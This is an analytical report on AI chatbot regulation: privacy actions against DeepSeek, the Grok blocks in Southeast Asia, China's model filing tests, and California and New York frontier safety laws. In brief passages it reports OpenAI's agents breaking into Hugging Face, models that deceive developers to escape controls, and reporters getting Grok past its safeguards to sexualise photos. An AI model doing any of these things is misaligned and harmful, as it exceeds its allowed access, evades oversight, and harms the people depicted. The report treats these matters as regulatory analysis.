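| No representative in South Korea | Named one after the first inquiry, although the PIPC still listed this among its recommendations in April |

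Several reports describe these changes, including Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) and, on the blocked transfers, The Express Tribune (2025). The PIPC also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the same force as an official correction order, and DeepSeek would have to report on its progress.

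Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. The PIPC did not formally readmit the app. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, had said DeepSeek could decide when to resume once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance at that point as only partial, so the app seems to have returned before the company had carried out all the recommendations. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* adds that the terms included follow-up audits. Auditors will find it hard to confirm the deletion because the copies were on another company's systems in China.

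While in force, the suspension also did little about the original harm. It covered only new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it. Anyone could still use the website, and the PIPC could only urge users not to enter personal information. If DeepSeek's date for blocking the transfers is right, users' prompts could have kept reaching Volcano Engine for 54 days after the suspension began.

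### Why Italy and South Korea ended differently

DeepSeek's response explains much of the difference. In Italy it denied that the law applied to it, so the Garante had nobody to negotiate with. In South Korea it named a representative, supplied documents and accepted a suspension. Nam said he knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The ChatGPT case supports this explanation, because the Garante had been willing to negotiate with a company that offered to cooperate.

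The regulators also had different objections. Nam accepted that other chatbots, including ChatGPT, send data abroad, but he objected that DeepSeek had done so without telling users or asking for their consent. The company could fix that with a new policy and a consent screen. The Garante objected to the storage in China itself. To satisfy it, DeepSeek might have had to move Italian users' data elsewhere or show that Chinese servers protected it adequately, and either would be far more expensive than translating a privacy policy.

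The regulators' speed also affected the outcome. The Garante imposed its ban two days after its first letter, instead of waiting the full 20 days it had allowed. That was defensible after DeepSeek's reply, but it left the company no time to change its mind. The PIPC spent weeks asking questions before the suspension and more than two months inspecting the service afterwards. This slower approach got more changes out of DeepSeek but left existing users exposed.

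DeepSeek may also have valued the South Korean market more than the Italian one, but there is little direct evidence of that. It had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter Italy, which may have reflected its real priorities or just been a legal defence.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

From late December 2025, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared to be wearing bikinis or less. In response, Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, restricted it the next day.

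Indonesia acted under a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, and Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, acted under the country's communications law. Neither relied on privacy law. The MCMC had first sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8, and it complained that the measures in their replies depended mainly on users reporting abuse. Reporting is a poor remedy for this harm because other people have usually seen an image by the time the victim finds it.

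X had already limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers on January 9, which made abusers easier to identify but did not stop them. On January 14, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. If these measures worked, they would address the complaint directly.

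Malaysia restored access to Grok on January 23, after 12 days, when the MCMC was satisfied that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia followed on February 1, after 22 days. X had sent the ministry a letter promising stronger technical protections, limits on some features and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry called the return conditional and warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations. Neither government issued anything as detailed as the Garante's nine conditions, so outsiders can compare X's promises only with a general demand to stop the abuse.

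In the best-known check, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in mid and late January, after X had announced the new limits. They uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok produced them in most cases, even when the reporters had warned that the person did not consent. The results show that X's announcement was not enough to establish that the safeguards worked, although some restrictions depended on location and Grok may have responded differently to users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur. Neither the ministry nor the MCMC appears to have published tests of its own.

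### How users got around the blocks

The simplest way around a national block is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT using the coding output of more than 8,000 users of the software platform GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around blocks also rose, according to data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The timing suggests that many programmers found a way to reach ChatGPT, though some may have gone back to working without it.

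Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT during the ban got the old version, without the notices and age gate that OpenAI later added, so the ban removed none of the risks that had led to it for them. The ban still put pressure on OpenAI, because the company lost Italians who did not bother with a VPN and could not openly sell subscriptions in Italy.

DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy on the day of the order, so users there did not need a VPN at first. Other companies can also run DeepSeek's open models on their own servers. This is a fairly good outcome for a privacy regulator, because someone in Italy who uses a copy hosted in Europe gets much the same model without sending any prompts to China.

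Grok is harder to address with a national block. Malaysia's restriction was easy to avoid with a VPN or a change of network settings, as Grok's own account on X said in an automated post. A user who evades it can harm other people with Grok, whereas evading a privacy block mostly puts the user's own data at risk. Neither Malaysia's nor Indonesia's block could stop users abroad from making sexualised images of women in those countries. To protect those women, X had to change what Grok would produce everywhere, but it promised to block such images only where they are illegal.

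## Registration of AI services in China

In China, a company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public, whereas Italy and South Korea acted against chatbots that people were already using. Chinese law calls this step a filing (备案), not a licence, but officials test the model and can refuse the registration. The United States reached a similar result with GPT-5.6 through an informal request, while China has a written procedure, a technical test and a public list of the services that passed.

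### Which services must register

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. According to the translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A bank that uses a model only for its own staff doesn't have to register it.

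Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet rules aimed at forums, chat groups and other places where people can spread views or organise. It is vague enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

A company with its own model files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) through the cyberspace office of its province or city. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed can register with the local office instead. For example, a travel firm that adds an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen model could register this way.

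By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, so the number of registered apps or functions more than doubled in ten months. The CAC notice omits failed and withdrawn applications, so it can't be used to calculate the pass rate.

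### From self-assessment to a filing number

The company, or an outside agency it pays, first checks the training data, model and safeguards against a technical standard and writes a report. The 2024 version of the standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), requires three people to sign a report prepared in-house. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part must all sign, which gives senior managers a personal reason not to exaggerate.

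The company then submits the report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the documents and can run its own tests on the model. If the office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing for further review. A successful service gets a filing number and a place on the public list.

The best account of the official tests is a July 2024 Financial Times report that officials were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and, after months, passed on the second attempt. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that companies can't learn everything they need to know from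 the published standard.

Local governments also have a reason to help their companies through the process. In January 2026, Beijing's city government announced that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial*, 2026). A city that advertises its filings is unlikely to want its cyberspace office to be known as the slowest in the country. However, the CAC's later review limits how much a lenient local office can help.

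### What the technical test measures

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version of the test in February 2024 as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a supporting document for the assessment that Article 17 requires. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on November 1, 2025. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended, so it is not binding in itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so any company seeking a number has a strong reason to follow it.

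Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
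| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in a medical or financial service |

The test starts with the training data. A company must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of such content. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

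To test the model's answers, the company builds three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update all three banks at least once a month, according to the translation of the newer standard in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

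The third question bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything political. It must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The bank for a specialised model can leave out subjects the model doesn't deal with, but the model must then refuse questions about them.

#### A failure and a pass

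Suppose a start-up tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples the standard allows. The model is cautious, so it does well on dangerous questions but also refuses 24 ordinary ones, such as when a dynasty ended. The company retrains it to refuse less often and tests it again.

| Test | Required result | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 900 of 1,000 | 940: pass | 915: pass |
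| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 294: pass | 287: pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | No more than 15 of 300 | 24: fail | 14: pass |

The first version fails because it refuses 8% of the harmless questions, and the limit is 5%. The second passes, although it gives more risky answers than the first. A little more retraining in the same direction might push the second version below 285 on the second test, so the company has a fairly narrow range to aim for.

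A 90% pass rate allows 100 of the 1,000 answers to contain a listed risk. Users of the finished service should see fewer failures, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard counts the model's raw output before filtering. The company also writes the questions and marks the answers, which is a greater weakness than the pass rate because the result depends partly on how hard the company tries to find its own model's failures. Officials run their own tests as a check on this, but their questions and pass rates are not public.

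The test also measures different things from the American reviews, which concentrate on whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons, but none of the question banks has a category for these dangers. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter that contained the warning. A model could therefore pass the published Chinese test easily and still alarm officials in Washington, or fail it without alarming them.

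### How the 2023 rules became softer

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on April 11, 2023 and took comments for a month. The final text, published in July, was easier on companies in several ways.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Every generative AI service offered to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
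| Internal use and research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
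| Users' identities | Users must give their real identity | No such rule in this text |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own, though officials can suspend a service |

The change on training data may have been the most valuable. No developer can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages, so the draft would have put every company in breach immediately. Removing the fines probably mattered much less, because they were under $15,000, a trivial amount for a large company.

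The reasons for the changes are not documented. Chinese companies had an interest in each change and could comment on the draft, but their comments are not public, so a company's request cannot be matched to a clause. The government also had its own reasons to soften the text. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. These two bodies are responsible for growth and innovation, and ChatGPT had just shown how far ahead American companies were. They could have asked for the same changes without any lobbying from companies.

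### Companies credited with the standards

The evidence that companies helped write the technical test is firmer, because both versions name the organisations that drafted them. The 2024 list includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and the company behind MiniMax. The 2025 list omits SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu and adds DeepSeek, 01.AI, Kuaishou, Lenovo and the phone maker Oppo. Of its 41 organisations, 23 are companies. The others are universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Neither list includes a foreign AI developer.

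A credit shows that an organisation participated, but not what it proposed or whether its proposals had any influence. The differences between the two versions give a few hints. The first version told companies to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure, and required them to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The second version dropped the supply-chain clause and lets each company set its own limit for users. Both changes save companies trouble, and dropping the clause spared those that relied on American chips an awkward assessment of their supply.

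However, the 2025 standard also added a requirement that companies inspect their models for hidden backdoors, and CSET notes that the final version gives much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The size of the question banks and the pass rates for answers and refusals did not change. If the companies on the drafting list were trying to weaken the test, they had little success with its central numbers. They may instead have valued knowing early what the test would contain, an advantage that firms outside the committee lacked.

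### Apple's search for a local partner

The Interim Measures do not ban foreign models, but the CAC can ask other agencies to block a service from abroad that breaks Chinese rules. TC260-003 also required companies that built services on another firm's foundation model to use one already on file. The 2025 standard's chapter on models omits this clause, but the easier local route is still open only to apps that call a filed model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so nobody knows whether the CAC would approve one.

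Apple had more to lose because it already sold iPhones in China. It introduced its AI features, Apple Intelligence, outside China in October 2024. The next month, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that a foreign company would face a long and difficult process unless it worked with a Chinese one. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) names Baidu as a second reported partner.

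Apple did not get approval quickly after finding a partner. On July 15, 2026, the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence was one of seven newly filed services that run on phones, according to Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives the filing number, which contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are a date, Apple had applied by June 16, 2025, 13 months before the announcement.

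The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC was holding up Apple's and Alibaba's applications because of the trade dispute with the United States. If so, the delay was a bargaining tool and had little to do with the model's answers. This is plausible because Alibaba's Qwen had been on file since 2023, so its risks were fairly well known. But the CAC announced six other phone services on the same day, so part of the wait may have come from how it handled phone services in general.

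Apple then needed a second clearance. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had to amend the network permits for Apple's phones so that they could carry Alibaba's models. The permit for one phone, the iPhone Duo, came through on September 29. On October 15, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, confirmed that the features had approval.

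Developers in China got a test version of Apple Intelligence in early November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). Apple planned to release it to iPhone owners in December, more than two years after it first launched elsewhere. The service has since gained registration for tablets and laptops, but Apple had not set a release date for those devices as of November 9, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). The first Chinese version has translation, writing tools and photo clean-up, but not the new AI version of Siri or the image generator Image Playground. ChinaTechNews adds that its text tools are limited.

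Alibaba gained a place on Apple's devices that no foreign AI company could take, and Chinese phone makers had two years to sell AI features that Apple could not match. One of them, Oppo, is credited on the 2025 standard, which introduced rules for models that run on a device. The device must screen the model's output with a keyword list, keep safety logs and be able to upload or export them. These requirements are awkward for Apple, which sells its phones partly on privacy. Oppo's own phones have to follow the same rules, so there is little reason to think Oppo wrote them to hurt Apple.

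### After a service launches

After a company receives a filing number, it must show users the filed model's name and number, a requirement the Cyberspace Administration of China repeated in November 2026. Under the Interim Measures, it must also stop any prohibited output, correct the model and report the matter to officials, who can demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. The 2025 standard adds constant monitoring, a channel for complaints and a new internal safety assessment after each important update. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. A company that updated its model every month would need twelve assessments a year if every update counted as important, but the company largely decides which updates count.

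Enforcement happens mostly through campaigns. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs. Its targets included unregistered services. In February 2026 the CAC acted against false content that lacked the required AI label, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Such totals show that officials look for violations, but they reveal little about the leading developers. If the CAC found a serious fault in a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, it could resolve it privately with the company, and outsiders might notice only that the model's answers had changed.

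## State safety laws in California and New York

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's AI Act or China's registration system, so legislators in two states wrote their own rules for frontier models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in 2025. SB 1047 would have let California go to court to stop a dangerous release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lobbying is easier to trace in these states than in Brussels or Beijing, because companies put their requests in letters that anyone can compare with the bills.

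### What SB 1047 would have required

In August 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047*. The version they passed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a company would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled. Before release, the bill required the company to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The company could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

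No official had to approve a launch. The company made its own judgement, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction if he disagreed. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could compare the company's protocol with those of its rivals when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

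In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as codifying commitments that the largest companies had already made. Several of these companies had written safety policies, but they had not agreed to let the state sue them for failing to follow them.

### Anthropic's requested amendments

In July 2024, Anthropic told the California Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators changed it substantially (Anthropic 2024). It objected most to enforcement before any harm had occurred, because safety methods were so new that officials might require the wrong ones. Instead, it wanted each company to write and publish its own safety protocol, and to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

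Legislators made some of these changes that August. Several others reappeared in SB 53 a year later.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm mainly to publication and honesty | Partly: narrower penalties, but injunctions still possible | Mostly: fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework |
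| Count a poor protocol against a company after a catastrophe | Yes | No such clause |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but a new board and an existing agency would regulate | No new regulator |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No | No such checks |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | No | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Leave contractors out of whistleblower protection | No | Yes |

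In 2024, Anthropic had proposed less supervision in return for clearer liability, and called the liability clause "the core of the proposal". SB 53 reduced the supervision but left out the clause, and Anthropic still endorsed it. The resemblance between SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal doesn't prove that the company's letter shaped the law, since other companies and the governor's own advisers also wanted a lighter bill.

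Legislators weakened SB 1047 in other ways too. They removed criminal penalties for perjury, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* links several of the changes to Anthropic's recommendations. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before a catastrophe, and Anthropic complained about this in its next letter. The Consumer Watchdog article wrongly says he could seek one only afterward.

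These concessions won little support. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems.

### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI sent its own letter on the same day as Anthropic's. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing that federal agencies should handle weapons risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It cited President Biden's executive order as evidence of federal progress, but Trump rescinded that order five months later. OpenAI also repeated Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Giving up Californian customers would have been expensive, so the threat to move jobs out of the state was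 probably more credible than the threat to withhold models.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was especially concerned about open models, because a developer could be held responsible for what other people did with a model after downloading it. The August amendments partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They also made anyone who modified a model responsible for the new version if they spent more than $10 million and used a set amount of computing power. Meta would still have had duties for modifications that fell below either threshold.

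Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his message at length.

Newsom's first objection, that SB 1047 didn't cover small models, can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties apply to even fewer companies. The objection matches an argument that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations say they made against SB 1047, though Newsom may have reached the same view independently.

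### SB 53 and what its opponents removed

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. As enacted, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it launches a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. The state doesn't prescribe any test or set an acceptable level of risk.

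Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their work concerns the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

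The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic, with recent revenue of about $183 million a day, takes in that much in about eight minutes. The fine applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

Wiener told Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) in August that he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry. The Assembly committee lists the resulting cuts and attributes them to the opposition's concerns. They included:

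- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- nine-tenths of the maximum fine, which had been $10 million;
- coverage of developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million by the main duties;
- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers;
- protection for contractors who report dangers;
- reports of some incidents that had not yet caused harm.

This is better evidence of lobbying than the drafts of the EU code, because a legislative committee gave the reason for the changes. After the cuts, the trade groups still wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and they complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million.

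### Why Anthropic endorsed SB 53

Anthropic announced its support on September 8, 2025, three days after the final amendments. In the letter the committee quotes, it gave two main reasons: the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" Anthropic had disliked in SB 1047, and it would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did. Anthropic preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

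Anthropic had to change little because it was endorsing practices it already followed, but it still had something to gain. It warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. If a rival stopped publishing risk assessments to launch faster, Anthropic would have to do the same or accept the disadvantage. SB 53 makes it less likely that Anthropic will face that choice.

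A desire to hurt competitors is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's endorsement. The bill exempted start-ups from its main duties, and Anthropic praised the exemption. Its large rivals could easily afford to comply. Independent audits would have raised their costs more, but Anthropic endorsed the bill after legislators had removed the audit requirement.

### OpenAI's request for recognition

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat AI developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Its chief global affairs officer made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI, the federal testing centre,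 so it would have qualified immediately. In return, it offered to consider being the first company to sign a "California Approach" based on the same standards.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument about duplication. Federal testers can use classified knowledge that California lacks, and describing the same test in three formats does not improve safety. But SB 53 required companies to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, and it did not require California to test models. A CAISI agreement does not impose those duties on companies, so accepting it as a substitute would have removed them.

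The request also gave companies credit for signing the EU code. As Lehane worded it, California would have considered a company that signed the code compliant even if the company then failed to report a serious incident.

The request mostly failed. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California's law. The EU code can't qualify because it is not federal, and a testing agreement with one company can't qualify because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

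OpenAI got some relief from paperwork. A company can include its state transparency report in the document it already publishes about a model, and it can reuse material written for the EU if that material meets California's requirements. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore override a duty to disclose information to California, if the agreement counts as a contract.

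### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 did. It would have required developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models to have a safety protocol, and would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

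California's Assembly committee described whistleblower protections in the bill, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found none. The committee linked to an earlier version of the bill, which probably explains the difference.

Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. She reportedly proposed replacing most of its text with California's. In December 2025 she signed the bill after the legislature agreed to pass amendments, a common practice in New York. The amended law adopts much of SB 53's wording and its $500 million revenue threshold. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

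New York copied parts of California's law but kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law while calling for a federal one.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | Assess critical harm before release; annual outside audit | Publish methods and a summary of results | Describe tests in a safety protocol and keep the results | Similar to SB 53 |
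| Power to stop a release | Ban on unreasonable risk, backed by injunctions | None | Ban on unreasonable risk | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
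| Covered firms | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Main duties: frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |

### Did lobbying gut the laws or make them possible?

The laws in both states leave out the strongest duties from earlier bills. Neither law bans unreasonably risky releases, requires outside audits, or requires developers to be able to shut down their models. Companies and their trade groups had opposed the stricter bills, and in California the committee's list of changes directly links many of the later cuts to opponents.

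Defenders of the compromises can reply that SB 1047 protected nobody because it was vetoed, even though it had passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15. SB 53 became law and made companies' safety promises enforceable. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. If Wiener had insisted on the 2024 bill, both states might have had no law.

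This defence works better for some cuts than for others. Both legislatures had passed a ban on dangerous releases, so the obstacle was the governors' signatures, and removing the ban probably made those easier to get. The case for dropping SB 53's audits is weaker. The bill had already passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly committee 10–0, the audits would not have begun until 2030, and Newsom's own experts had emphasised independent evaluation. He might have vetoed the bill over the audits, but nothing in his earlier veto message suggests it. Lobbying probably got the audits removed, and the bill probably could have become law with them.

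### Compliance so far

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers' first step was mostly to adapt existing documents. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025.

The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required additional safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under SB 53 because only the attorney general can.

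The dispute also shows a drawback of enforcing companies' own promises, which is that a company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its framework vague. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. But a company could comply and still make its promises easier to keep.

SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 would have. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, SB 53 may not have required a report. Most of its categories involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The case for requiring a report would have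 been stronger under that definition, and the report would have been due within 72 hours.

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the reports that doesn't name the companies. New York's amended law takes effect the same day, so developers have no record of compliance there yet.

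## Lobbying Congress over a national AI law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind developers unless Congress preempts them, meaning that it displaces state laws with a federal one. Preemption would also free developers from any stricter law another state might pass. In return for preemption, companies have offered Congress more openness, testing and outside audits. Congress has passed neither preemption nor safety rules.

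### Why developers want one law

The usual argument for preemption is that it would avoid duplicate state rules. In a draft statute, Ball warned of a "proliferating patchwork" of rules on how developers design, train, test and release models. He thought it would fragment safety practices and hurt start-ups and open-source projects in particular. He would let states keep regulating how people use AI and keep their consumer protection, contract and criminal laws.

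Frontier developers still face few state safety laws. California's and New York's are so similar that a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's too. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. A company with billions in revenue can afford to comply with a few similar laws. Preemption is more valuable to it for blocking future state laws, since a state could revive the ban on unreasonably risky releases that legislators in California and New York both once passed.

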